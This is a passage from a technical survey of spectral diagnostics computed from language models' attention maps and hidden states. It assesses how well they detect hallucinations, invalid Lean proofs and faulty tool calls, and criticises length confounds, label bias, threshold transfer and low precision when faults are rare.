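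This result is compatible with the close relation between the two measures. Averaged over all heads of Pythia-160M, φ̂ and σ₂ have a correlation of −0.99 across texts, but much of that shared variation can come from the degrees. The test removes this part, and the small remainder can still separate the labels.

Dahlem and colleagues ran another comparison using randomised maps that keep the entropy of attention. On HaluEval, BERT's adjusted scores rose from 0.69 to 0.77 for conductance and from 0.70 to 0.79 for σ₂, while most other models' scores changed little. The signal is therefore unlikely to be merely an artefact of estimating spectra from short texts. The comparison does not rule out a common cause, such as the difficulty or wording of the response, and it cannot show whether changing a head's attention would make the model more accurate.

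## Spectra that include the hidden states

Diagnostics from graph signal processing combine the attention map with the tokens' hidden states, which the map itself does not contain. They treat the hidden states as values on the nodes of the attention graph and measure how much these values change across its edges. Most of these diagnostics therefore depend on eigenvectors and activations, which a list of attention eigenvalues does not include. Other detectors use only the spectrum of the hidden states.

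### Signals on the attention graph

A graph signal assigns a number to every node. Here the nodes are tokens. Let X be the matrix of hidden states at one layer, with a row x_i for each token, so that each column of X is a signal. The graph's weight matrix S is the average over heads of the layer's symmetrised attention maps, and its Laplacian is L = D − S.

L has n perpendicular eigenvectors u₁, …, uₙ of length 1, with eigenvalues 0 = λ₁ ≤ λ₂ ≤ … ≤ λₙ. The Laplacian identity gives u_mᵀLu_m = λ_m, so an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue changes little across strong edges, and one with a large eigenvalue changes a lot. They correspond to low and high frequencies in sound. The graph Fourier transform writes the hidden states as a mixture of these modes:

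x̂_m = u_mᵀX

The energy of mode m is e_m = ‖x̂_m‖². The energies add up to ‖X‖², the sum of all squared entries of X, and p_m = e_m/‖X‖² is the share of mode m. The usual diagnostics are:

| Diagnostic | Formula | Uses hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet energy E | Σ_{i<j} S_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖² | Yes |
| Smoothness | 1 − E/(λₙ‖X‖²) | Yes |
| High-frequency energy ratio (HFER) | sum of p_m over m > n/2 | Yes |
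| Spectral entropy | −Σ p_m log p_m | Yes |
| Fiedler value | λ₂ | No |

*A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (Bao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) derives a second expression for the Dirichlet energy, E = Σ λ_m e_m. The Dirichlet energy is low when tokens that attend strongly to each other have similar hidden states. HFER is the share of energy in the upper half of the modes. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the energy is spread across modes, and its exponential is the effective number of modes.

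Papers use the name "spectral entropy" for different quantities. *Spectral Archaeology* (Noël, 2026) computes it from the Laplacian eigenvalues, without the hidden states, so its values are not comparable with those from the formula above.

### The two retrieval maps again

The earlier maps for Anna's and Ben's ages show what the hidden states add. In the first map, token 3 attends mainly to Anna's age and token 4 to Ben's. In the second, this is reversed. After symmetrisation, swapping the labels of tokens 3 and 4 turns one graph into the other, apart from the self-loops. Both Laplacians therefore have the eigenvalues 0, 0.330, 0.700 and 0.970.

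Suppose each hidden state is a single number, 1 for the tokens about Anna (1 and 3) and −1 for the tokens about Ben (2 and 4). In the first map, the edges from tokens 3 and 4 to the ages they need have weight 0.30 and join equal values. In the second map, the edges from tokens 3 and 4 that have weight 0.30 join opposite values.

| | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Fiedler value | 0.330 | 0.330 |
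| Dirichlet energy | 1.60 | 3.60 |
| Smoothness | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| HFER | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Three of the diagnostics clearly separate the maps, but spectral entropy does not. In each map, 89% of the energy is in one mode and 11% is in another, and entropy does not depend on which of the two has the higher frequency.

The separation depends on a mismatch between the attention and the hidden states. If the model had already confused the two people, token 3 would have the value −1 and token 4 the value 1. The mistake would then be consistent, so the hidden states would be as smooth over the second map as in the correct retrieval, with the same energy (1.60) and HFER (0.11).

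HFER can also change while attention stays the same. Adding 2 to all four hidden states puts 80% of the energy in the constant mode u₁ and lowers the second map's HFER from 0.89 to 0.18. Rotating all the hidden states together doesn't change any of the diagnostics, because only the states' lengths and the angles between them matter. So the diagnostics can't identify the particular direction in which a model stores a fact, which a linear probe can use.

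### Valid and invalid proofs

*Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) tested whether these diagnostics can distinguish valid mathematical proofs from invalid ones. The problems come from MiniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems written for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The evaluation set contained 154 valid proofs by humans and 300 invalid ones by language models. Seven models, ranging from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, each read the finished proofs, and the detector compared one diagnostic from one layer with a threshold.

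Noël reports effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between the two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation. If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, a d of 3.30 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99, and a d of 0.78 to about 0.71.

| Model | Best diagnostic | Size of d | Nested cross-validation | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Fiedler value, layer 0 | 3.02 | 83.9% | 78.0% |
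| Llama-3.2-3B | HFER, layer 11 | 2.97 | 82.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HFER, layer 30 | 3.00 | 85.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Spectral entropy, layer 0 | 2.93 | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HFER, layer 26 | 2.43 | 85.0% | 80.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Smoothness, layer 25 | 3.30 | 84.8% | 75.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Smoothness, layer 26 | 2.09 | 83.9% | 73.6% |

Noël obtained accuracies of 85.9% to 95.6% by fitting the threshold to all the data. Nested cross-validation, which selects the diagnostic, layer and threshold on one part of the data and measures accuracy on another, gives 82.8% to 85.9%. These lower figures are a better guide to performance on new proofs.

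The effect was much weaker on informal mathematics. When Llama-3.2-1B processed 227 worked solutions to problems from the MATH dataset, the largest d was 0.78, for the Fiedler value at layer 14. The detector classified 77.1% of the solutions correctly, about one more solution than always choosing the more common class, which would score 76.6%. On a balanced subset of 106 solutions, its accuracy was 68.4%. Noël therefore limits the paper's claims to formal proofs in Lean.

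Some of the reported numbers do not fit the definitions. The Dirichlet energy lies between 0 and λₙ‖X‖², so smoothness must lie between 0 and 1. Noël's tables list average smoothness values as high as 1.012 and as low as −0.144 for invalid proofs. The code presumably computes something other than the published formula. This matters because the study's largest effect is for smoothness. Noël also reports a d of 3.00 when weighting each head by its total attention and 2.91 when weighting all heads equally. Every row of an attention map sums to 1, so all heads have the same total attention and the two results should be identical.

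Smoothness works best for Mistral-7B, which Noël attributes to the model's sliding-window attention. But the window holds 4,096 tokens and typical proofs have fewer than 1,000, so the window excluded nothing during these tests. Smoothness also works best for Phi-3.5-mini, which Noël lists as using full attention.

### Human and model authorship

In the original data, humans wrote every valid proof and a model wrote every invalid one, so the detector could have learned to recognise authorship rather than validity. Noël answers this objection with two controls.

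The first compares only model-generated proofs, 16 correct ones that Lean had rejected for technical reasons and 16 with real logical errors. The Fiedler value at the final layer separated the two groups with a d of 1.30 (p = 0.002), but the other diagnostics showed no significant difference. Noël describes this result as suggestive. It is weaker still because the correct proofs were found through the detector, which had classified them as valid before anyone inspected them, so a spectral difference between the groups is partly a consequence of that selection.

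For the second control, Noël made 40 variants of human proofs by deleting steps or substituting incorrect lemmas, and compared them with the 154 originals using Llama-3.2-1B. HFER at the final layer rose from 0.331 to 0.378 (d = 1.10), and the changes were significant for all eight combinations of diagnostic and layer. This is the best evidence in the study that the diagnostics respond to something besides authorship. The increase in HFER is about 40% of the gap between valid and invalid proofs in the main comparison, where invalid proofs averaged 0.450.

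However, deleting a step also shortens the proof, and an incorrect lemma may just be an unexpected word, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of broken logic from those of disrupted text. A further control could make equally visible edits that keep the proof valid, such as deleting a redundant step or replacing a lemma with another that works.

The large effects at layer 0 suggest that surface features matter a good deal. Each query and key in a model's first layer depends only on one token's identity and position, so the Fiedler value there can reflect only vocabulary, formatting and length, not any reasoning about the proof. It still separated the classes with a d of 3.02 in Llama-3.2-1B.

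Effect sizes also shrink as proofs become more complex. For Llama-3.1-8B, d was 6.69 for proofs with a single tactic (a Lean command that performs a proof step) and 1.31 for those with seven or more. A single-tactic proof has little logical structure to measure, so wording more easily explains the larger effect. Noël instead emphasises that d remains large by the usual conventions in every group.

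### Corrected labels

Noël inspected the proofs that the detector classified as valid but Lean had rejected, and often found them correct. One was a proof that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, which Lean rejected because it ran out of time. Noël concludes that the diagnostics track logical coherence, which the paper calls "Platonic validity", rather than whether Lean accepts a proof.

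The main results use labels that Noël corrected on this basis. The correction relabeled 33 to 51 proofs per model from invalid to valid. Each had counted as a detector error before the correction and as a success after it. For Llama-3.1-8B, undoing the 39 label changes while keeping the same threshold would lower the detector's accuracy from 94.1% to about 85.5%.

Two raters audited 51 of the relabelled proofs and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement):

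| Reason for rejection by Lean | Share |
|---|---|
| Valid, with minor structural problems | 37.3% |
| Missing imports or other environment problems | 27.5% |
| Timeout or computational limit | 13.7% |
| Incomplete, with the model admitting failure | 13.7% |
| Syntax or version problems | 7.8% |

The audit confirms that Lean's verdict is an imperfect label. It also shows that some of the relabelled items were not proofs, yet the corrected totals appear to include them. The number of valid proofs now varies from 187 to 205 depending on which model processed them, when it should be the same for every model. A fairer correction would have raters examine a random sample of the proofs Lean rejected, without knowing the detector's verdict. This would also reveal correct proofs that both Lean and the detector had rejected.

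The label changes may explain why nested cross-validation gives much lower accuracy than the fitted thresholds. Noël attributes the gap to calibration, but a single threshold is easy to set when the groups are three standard deviations apart. Moving it by 20% lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by less than 5 points. The relabelled proofs make up 7% to 11% of the data, which is close to the gap for several models. The nested figures may therefore use the original labels, though Noël does not say so. In that case the accuracy to beat would be 66%, the share of invalid proofs in the original data, not 57%.

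### Reranking candidate proofs

A simpler score, the log-probability that the model assigns to the text, separated valid from invalid proofs better than HFER, with an AUROC of 0.979 against 0.962. Noël replies that HFER is more useful for proof search. In this test, Llama-3.1-8B generated 16 candidate proofs for each problem, and each method selected one:

| Selection method | Correct selections | AUROC |
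|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.4% | |
| Log-probability | 29.8% | 0.979 |
| Token entropy | 30.4% | 0.971 |
| HFER | 34.2% | 0.962 |
| Log-probability and HFER combined | 37.1% | 0.988 |

On Phi-3.5-mini, HFER selected a correct proof for 37.8% of problems and log-probability for 31.2%. Noël attributes this to log-probability favouring fluent but incoherent proofs, which HFER penalises. Another reason may be that AUROC compares proofs of different problems, so a score can do well by separating easy problems from hard ones, which does not help to choose among 16 proofs of the same problem. The combination's better result suggests that HFER contains information that log-probability lacks, although Noël gives no confidence intervals for these gains.

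According to the paper's abstract, its method reaches 98% of the AUROC of a fully supervised probe without using any labels. In the detailed results, the supervised probe has an AUROC of 0.981, while HFER has 0.962 with 50 labelled examples and 0.923 with none. The 98% therefore matches the result with 50 labelled examples, and the figure without labels is 94%.

### Tool calls

*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* applies the same diagnostics to tool calls, which are a model's instructions to an external program. An error is a call with an invented function name, a wrong parameter value or an invalid structure. Three models each produced 1,000 general-purpose calls, with error rates of 20.0% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 20.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

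In the headline result, smoothness at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B caught 213 of the 217 errors, a recall of 98.2%. Precision was 23.6%, which implies about 903 flagged calls (213 / 0.236), about 690 of them valid. The monitor therefore flagged 88% of the valid calls and let only about 97 of the 1,000 calls through, including four with errors.

Flagging 903 calls at random would catch about 196 errors at a precision of 21.7%, so the diagnostic caught only 17 more errors than chance. Its AUROC was 0.541. It also flagged most of the valid calls, which a threshold could avoid if errors produced an unmistakable collapse in Llama's internal state. The paper nevertheless calls Llama a "Loud Liar" and interprets the high recall as evidence that its internal state collapses when it makes an error.

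The paper's appendix also discusses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. This method reached a recall of 99% to 100% on Qwen's calls, but its precision was equal to the error rate. The appendix calls this recall "illusory" because the method flags nearly everything. The same reasoning applies to the layer 26 result, whose precision is only 1.9 points above the error rate.

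Combinations of five diagnostics did considerably better. The last two columns below follow from the reported recall and precision.

| Monitor | Errors caught | AUROC | Calls flagged | Valid calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, smoothness at layer 26 | 213 of 217 | 0.541 | 903 | 88% |
| Llama, five diagnostics chosen for recall | 212 of 217 | 0.789 | 624 | 53% |
| Llama, five diagnostics chosen for AUROC | 171 of 217 | 0.845 | 350 | 23% |
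| Mistral, spectral entropy at layer 3 | 196 of 207 | not given | 891 | 88% |
| Mistral, five diagnostics chosen for AUROC | 170 of 207 | 0.900 | 281 | 14% |

The method in the second row catches only one error fewer than the single diagnostic in the first row and flags about 280 fewer calls, so the single diagnostic is a poor choice even when recall matters most. The Mistral combination in the last row shows that the diagnostics contain real information about tool errors. But four diagnostics from each of 32 layers give 128 candidates and about 265 million possible sets of five, so some of the score of the best set found in a search may be due to chance.

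On financial tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, three diagnostics together had 86.1% recall and 81.0% precision. Precision was high partly because 61.3% of the calls contained errors, and the monitor still flagged about a third of the valid calls. Although the paper says the method needs no labelled training data, it recommends using 50 to 100 labelled calls to set the thresholds for each deployment.

### Differences unrelated to truth

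The diagnostics also respond to properties of a text unrelated to errors. Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B sequences of three-digit numbers. Some sequences were constant, some repeated a cycle of 2 to 64 values, and some came from chaotic systems. With enough context, the chaotic sequences produced a lower Fiedler value, a higher HFER and a larger effective number of modes than the regular ones. For cycles of 32 and 64 values, the Fiedler value first fell as it did for chaotic sequences, then rose again after about 300 and 400 tokens, respectively, as the context included more repetitions.

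Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened these differences, so they depend on order and not only on which numbers appear. Measures computed from attention or hidden states alone followed the same broad trends, but the graph diagnostics separated the types of sequence more clearly. None of the sequences is true or false, yet the chaotic ones show the same low connectivity and high HFER as invalid proofs, so a monitor may partly be measuring how irregular a text is.

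Grammar can have an even larger effect. In *Spectral Archaeology*, Noël returned to the drop in the Fiedler value that English passives cause in Phi-3-mini. The value fell from about 0.90 to 0.14 at layer 2, and to 0.08 at layer 3, although the active and passive versions mean essentially the same thing. For comparison, the d of 3.02 in Llama-3.2-1B came from Fiedler values of 0.536 for valid proofs and 0.412 for invalid ones.

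The direction of the effect also varies. *Geometry of Reason* associates high spectral entropy with valid proofs, whereas the tool-call study associates it with errors. In the study that introduced the framework, Noël found that false statements about the world raised the final Fiedler value of GPT-2 slightly, from 0.77 to 0.81, but lowered that of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.80 to 0.20. When GPT-2 models read such statements, HFER and spectral entropy mostly stayed within the normal range for true statements. Contradictions such as "Two plus two equals seven" raised HFER in GPT-2 from 0.14 to 0.22, though the study used only three runs per type of statement. These results suggest that a plausible falsehood changes the diagnostics much less than an obvious one.

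### Free-energy signatures

A recent variant returns to eigenvalues alone but uses all of them. Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, treats the eigenvalues of the symmetrised Laplacian as the energy levels of a physical system and computes its free energy,

F(β) = −(1/β) log Σ e^(−βλ_k)

A large β emphasises the smallest eigenvalues, and a small β averages over all of them. With three related functions, this gives 90 numbers per layer as input to a logistic regression. Khazem proves that knowing the sum exactly for all β would determine every eigenvalue, but acknowledges that the eigenvalues cannot determine the smoothness or HFER of the hidden states. The two retrieval maps are an example of this limit, since their free energies are identical.

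Across six models and six datasets, the full set of features had a mean AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.739 for Noël's four diagnostics and 0.698 for the ten largest Laplacian eigenvalues. Khazem's ablation study reports 0.798 for the same features, and this unexplained difference is larger than the lead over Noël's diagnostics. It is also unclear how the baseline was computed, because Khazem describes using the final token's hidden state as the graph signal, but a graph signal needs a value for every token. The comparison therefore does not establish whether hidden states improve detection.

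### Hidden-state covariance

Other detectors measure how widely the hidden states spread, without using attention. EigenScore, which *INSIDE* (2024) introduced, asks the model the same question several times and represents each answer by one hidden-state vector. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) gives the formula for N answers as

(1/N) log det(Σ + αI)

where Σ is the N × N covariance matrix of the answer vectors and α is a small constant that keeps the determinant above zero. For a normal distribution, the log-determinant of the covariance equals the differential entropy up to scale and a constant, so the score measures how much the answers vary in meaning.

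With two answers whose centred vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity c, Σ has the eigenvalues 1 + c and 1 − c. Setting α to 0.001 gives these scores:

| Similarity of the answers | EigenScore |
|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | −3.11 |
| 0.95 | −1.15 |
| 0.20 | −0.02 |

A high score indicates disagreement among the model's answers, which the method treats as a sign of hallucination. The score is low if the model gives the same false answer every time, whether from a misconception or a lie.

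Implementations differ in what they use as an answer's vector. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, averages the hidden states over all tokens of the answer, while *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) takes only the last token's state from each of ten answers.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that LLM-Check's hidden score applies the same kind of calculation as EigenScore to the tokens within a single response. It therefore measures variety within that response rather than disagreement between several responses. Yeats and colleagues write the score as the log-determinant of an m × m matrix, divided by m, the number of tokens, and interpret it as the logarithm of the volume that the hidden states span. Two perpendicular hidden states span much more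 volume than two nearly parallel ones.

Researchers disagree on whether greater variety is a good sign. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* takes a high average log singular value as evidence of complete and reliable representations. *D-Score* treats a high count of large singular values as a warning, on the hypothesis that unsupported claims activate extra directions associated with conflict or uncertainty. For example, if one text has singular values of 10, 5 and 5 and another has 10, 1 and 1, the first has both a higher average logarithm (1.84 against 0.77) and more singular values above 30% of the largest (three against one). It would therefore rate as more reliable under the first method but more suspect under the second.

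Ettori's EigenTrack trains a classifier on labelled examples to learn which changes in the covariance spectrum to flag, so it doesn't need a direction chosen in advance. Its moving window also lets it respond to a shift partway through an answer, which a single score for the whole text would average out.

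## What the reported detection scores mean in use

Published AUROCs tend to overstate how well a spectral monitor would work in deployment. Part of the score may come from differences in response length. An operator also has to choose a threshold, which may not carry over to another model. Faults are usually much rarer in practice than in benchmarks.

### Why spectra depend on length

If token i spreads its attention evenly over the i tokens it can attend to, its self-attention weight is 1/i, so later tokens contribute smaller eigenvalues whether or not the text is true. For a text of n tokens, LLM-Check's attention score is then −log(n!)/n, or roughly 1 − log n. The largest sink score, which belongs to the first token, is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n.

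| Tokens | Attention score | Largest sink score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.51 | 0.293 |
| 100 | −3.64 | 0.052 |
| 1,000 | −5.91 | 0.007 |

Real heads do not attend uniformly, and a head that always gives half its attention to the start marker has a largest sink score of about 0.5 at any length. But the effect of length can easily exceed the differences that monitors look for. In the earlier television programme example, the true and false titles differed by 0.43 in mean log self-attention. Under uniform attention, moving a title about 54% further into the text would change its mean by the same amount.

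Dahlem and colleagues find that length also affects hidden-state methods. LLM-Check's hidden score contains a term that grows with log(n − 1), where n is the number of tokens, because the method centres the hidden states first. EigenTrack compares its eigenvalues with those expected from pure noise, which depend on the ratio of the hidden-state dimension to the number of tokens. Simple corrections for length can fail. In GPT-2, the spectral feature λ₂ had a correlation of 0.78 with length, and dividing λ₂ by √n changed the correlation to −0.61.

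Response length often predicts the label, so a detector can score well on some benchmarks just by counting tokens. Dahlem and colleagues scored 300 samples from each benchmark by response length alone. The AUROC was only 0.56 for TruthfulQA, but it was 0.74 for MedHallu and reached 0.96 for HaluEval.

### Length-controlled AUROC

Dahlem and colleagues remove the effect of length in three steps:

1. They sort the answers by response length and divide them into bins of equal size. They use the smallest number of bins for which each bin has at least 25 pairs of one hallucinated and one sound answer, and the rank correlation between score and length within each bin is below 0.10 in size.
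2. Within each bin, they fit a straight line that predicts the score from length. They replace each score with its residual, the actual score minus the predicted one.
3. They compute the AUROC of the residuals in each bin and average the results, weighting each bin by its number of pairs.

Suppose that a benchmark has 300 answers in three bins:

| Bin | Hallucinated | Sound | Pairs | Weight | AUROC of residuals |
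|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 95 | 475 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Medium | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Long | 95 | 5 | 475 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

The length-controlled AUROC is 0.71. A detector that used only an answer's length bin would have an ordinary AUROC of 0.90 on these answers and a length-controlled AUROC of 0.50.

The correction lowered AUROCs by up to 0.28. For conductance in Pythia-160M on HaluEval, the AUROC fell by 0.13. It fell by about 0.09 for hidden-state features and hardly changed for the entropy of the model's output probabilities.

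Length control leaves less data. In the example, only 3,450 of the 22,500 possible pairs fall within a single bin. HaluEval is similar, since the share of hallucinated answers is a few percent in its shortest quarter and about 99% in its longest, so the result depends mostly on answers of medium length. Length control also removes any real signal that varies with length, so a length-controlled AUROC measures what a spectrum adds to a token count.

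Noël also checked for length effects by measuring accuracy in five groups of proofs sorted by length, and found that it ranged from 91.1% to 97.8%. This is less conclusive than a length-controlled AUROC, because Noël does not give the share of valid proofs in each group. If nearly all the proofs in a group had the same label, a detector that relied on length could be highly accurate there.

### Length bias in the labels

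Length can also affect the labels. Many studies label answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a short reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". The match covers all of the reference but only one of the answer's six words, so the ROUGE-L score is 2/7, or about 0.29. With the common threshold of 0.3, this correct answer is labeled a hallucination. A detector whose score rises with length would then get credit for flagging it.

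In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) formally analyse how labelling errors affect AUROC. Errors that are independent of the detector's score can pull AUROCs towards 0.5 without favouring one method over another, but errors correlated with the score systematically distort the ranking of detectors. Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures with seven labelling methods, on four models and four datasets. Baselines that used only answer length were competitive when the labels came from comparing wording or text embeddings, but ranked last when another language model judged the answers. Of the labelling methods, language-model judges also agreed best with human annotators on a sample of 450 answers.

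Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, examined some of the spectral detectors directly. They used answers to three sets of factual questions and labels from GPT-4o-mini. EigenScore had a correlation with length of 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.89 for Mistral-7B. The average AUROCs were:

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank of the hidden states | 0.678 | 0.697 |
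| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of their lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

The length baselines do better in the work of Janiak and colleagues than in that of Santilli and colleagues, even though a language model produced both sets of labels. Part of the difference may be that Janiak and colleagues also use the lengths of several sampled answers, which reflect how consistent the model is. The length of a single answer was the weakest detector they compared for Llama, though not for Mistral.

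Replacing ROUGE labels with the judge's labels lowered EigenScore's AUROC from 0.873 to 0.669 for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open. The largest reduction was for perplexity, from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a 31% reduction from the original score; the 45.9% reported in the abstract is the reduction divided by the lower score.

These results also help to interpret LapEigvals, for which Binkowski and colleagues report only ordinary AUROCs. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, Janiak and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.640 using only the length of one answer, while LapEigvals reached 0.889 with the same judge. The prompts and sampling settings differed, but length is unlikely to explain most of the LapEigvals result.

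Language-model judges make systematic errors too. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic labels with human labels for 900 answers. Two human annotators agreed closely with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.81), but the automatic methods agreed with them substantially less. A common error was to mark a correct answer as hallucinated because it contained a true detail missing from the reference. Asking the judge whether the answer was factually correct, rather than whether the reference supported it, reduced this error for most combinations of judge and model. Longer answers have more room for extra details, so even a judge's errors may correlate with length.

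### Thresholds and "training-free" detection

A threshold for one model can be useless for another. Noël applied a threshold that had classified 94.1% of proofs correctly with Llama-3.1-8B to three other models:

| Model | Accuracy with the transferred threshold | Accuracy of always answering "invalid" |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48.9% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8% | 58.8% |

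The diagnostics have different typical values in each model. At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average HFER was 0.170 for valid proofs and 0.333 for invalid ones. At the final layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the averages were 0.332 and 0.450. A threshold of 0.25, about halfway between the two Llama-3.1-8B averages, would reject the average valid proof in Llama-3.2-1B.

The paper's detailed results show that the direction of the effect can change within a single model, although Noël states that it transfers. In Llama-3.2-3B, valid proofs had lower spectral entropy than invalid ones at layer 25 (1.82 against 2.45) and higher entropy at layer 27 (3.03 against 2.44). Conductance also reverses direction between HaluEval and MedHallu, so an operator has to establish the direction for each diagnostic, layer and type of text.

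Noël recommends about 50 labelled examples for calibrating a new model, and Dahlem and colleagues recommend 50 to 100. That is enough when the signal is strong. But if the true AUROC is 0.60, which is typical of the conductance results outside HaluEval, a sample of 25 hallucinated and 25 sound answers has, by a standard approximation, about an 11% chance of giving an AUROC below 0.5, which would reverse the apparent direction of the signal. With 50 of each, the chance is about 4%.

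Low false-alarm rates are also hard to estimate from small samples. If a monitor raises no alarm on 50 sound answers, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6% (at 95% confidence). Noël chose thresholds on about 90 proofs and tested them on about 90 others, and accuracy fell by 1 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model.

"Training-free" means that the diagnostic is computed without learned parameters. The operator still uses labels to choose the diagnostic, layer, direction and threshold. In Noël's comparison with supervised probes, 50 labelled examples raised the AUROC of HFER. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so the labels must have influenced something else, perhaps the choice of layer.

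LapEigvals needs more labels because it trains a probe, and that probe cannot be used on a model with a different number of layers or heads. LapEigvals also needs at least as many tokens as the eigenvalues it keeps per head, up to 100, so it cannot be used on some short exchanges.

### Rare faults

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad answers and flags 10% of sound ones, and one answer in 1,000 is bad. Of 100,000 answers, 100 are bad, and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,990 of the 99,900 sound answers. Its precision is 90/10,080, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer would read about 112 flagged answers for each bad one.

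Benchmarks conceal this problem because they contain so many hallucinations. In the sample of Valjakka and colleagues, human annotators marked 44.7% of the answers by Llama-3-8B as hallucinated. The sample was not meant to estimate how often models hallucinate in general use. For the same monitor, precision depends on the share of bad answers as follows:

| Share of bad answers | Precision |
|---|---|
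| 44.7% | 88% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would be better than most of the spectral detectors. If the scores of sound and bad answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, such a monitor has an AUROC of about 0.965. Under that assumption, LapEigvals' AUROC of 0.889 corresponds to 67% recall at a 10% false-alarm rate and 27% at a 1% rate. The assumption may overstate recall. For LLM-Check's attention score, it predicts 21% recall at a 5% false-alarm rate, but the measured recall was 15%.

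If one answer in 1,000 is bad, a monitor with 90% recall would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be justified. Confirming such a low rate would take about 3,300 sound answers with no false alarms. Rare faults also make calibration harder, because an operator would have to label about 25,000 answers from ordinary use to find 25 bad ones. Artificial examples are easier to collect but may differ from the real faults.

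A monitor with low precision can still be useful if a second check is available. In the example, the flagged tenth of the answers contains 90% of the bad ones, so a slower, more accurate check could be run on only that tenth. This works only if the first monitor lets most sound answers through. The tool-call monitor did not, since it flagged 88% of the valid calls.

### Access to attention maps

Attention-based monitors need a model's internals, so users of a closed model cannot run them through an ordinary API. Even with an open model, attention maps are usually unavailable by default because most systems use FlashAttention, a GPU routine that computes attention in small blocks and writes only the final output to main memory. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), FlashAttention makes attention two to four times faster without changing the result, and its memory use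 grows linearly with sequence length instead of quadratically.

Noël and *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* turn on an option that returns the full attention maps. For a text of 32,000 tokens, one map in 16-bit precision takes about 2 GB. The 32 maps in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B take about 66 GB, and the maps for the whole model take 2.1 TB. A monitor can process and discard the maps one at a time, but this loses much of FlashAttention's speed.

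Some summaries do not require the full attention map. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) sorts attention statistics by how a GPU routine can compute them exactly without storing the map. Some add almost no work to the normal attention calculation, and others need a second pass. A token's self-attention weight depends on one score and the softmax total for its row, which FlashAttention already tracks. A sink score adds up weights from many rows, each with its own total, so the routine has to return to the scores after computing those totals. The new routines, tested on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B, could remove the main practical obstacle to using LapEigvals and SinkProbe.

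### Computing the spectrum

The cost of a spectral summary varies greatly with the kind of eigenvalues or eigenvectors it uses:

| Summary | Required calculation | Growth with n tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Raw eigenvalues, LLM-Check's attention score | Read the diagonal | n |
| LapEigvals, SinkProbe | Average each column | n² |
| Fiedler value, smoothness, σ₂ | Find a few extreme eigenvalues or singular values | about n² per value |
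| HFER, spectral entropy | Find most or all eigenvectors | n³ |

The third row relies on iterative methods such as Lanczos, which repeatedly multiply a matrix by a vector and recover its extreme eigenvalues from the results. Noël timed a full eigendecomposition against a Lanczos calculation of 50 values on an A100 GPU. With 1,000 tokens, the full eigendecomposition took 264 milliseconds and Lanczos took 60 milliseconds. With 10,000 tokens, they took 47.3 seconds and 0.77 seconds, respectively.

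Noël extrapolates that 32,000 tokens would take 5.1 minutes, or 5 seconds with the Lanczos version, and describes the Lanczos version as fast enough for real-time use. These estimates look too low. Scaling up the 10,000-token times by the stated growth rates gives about 26 minutes, or 8 seconds with Lanczos. The speed-up also does not extend to every diagnostic. For a text of 10,000 tokens, HFER depends on 5,000 modes, so the 50 extreme values from Lanczos cannot determine it exactly.

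Iterative methods might also work without storing the map, since an attention routine already multiplies the map by the value vectors and could multiply it by other vectors in the same way. Symmetrised maps would also need the product with the transpose, which the model computes during training but not in normal use.

### Which models researchers have tested

As of late 2026, most of the evidence comes from open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Binkowski and colleagues tested LapEigvals on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Dahlem and colleagues covered a wider range of designs, but ran their most detailed experiments on models such as GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. The largest model they tested was Llama-3.1-8B, which uses grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values.

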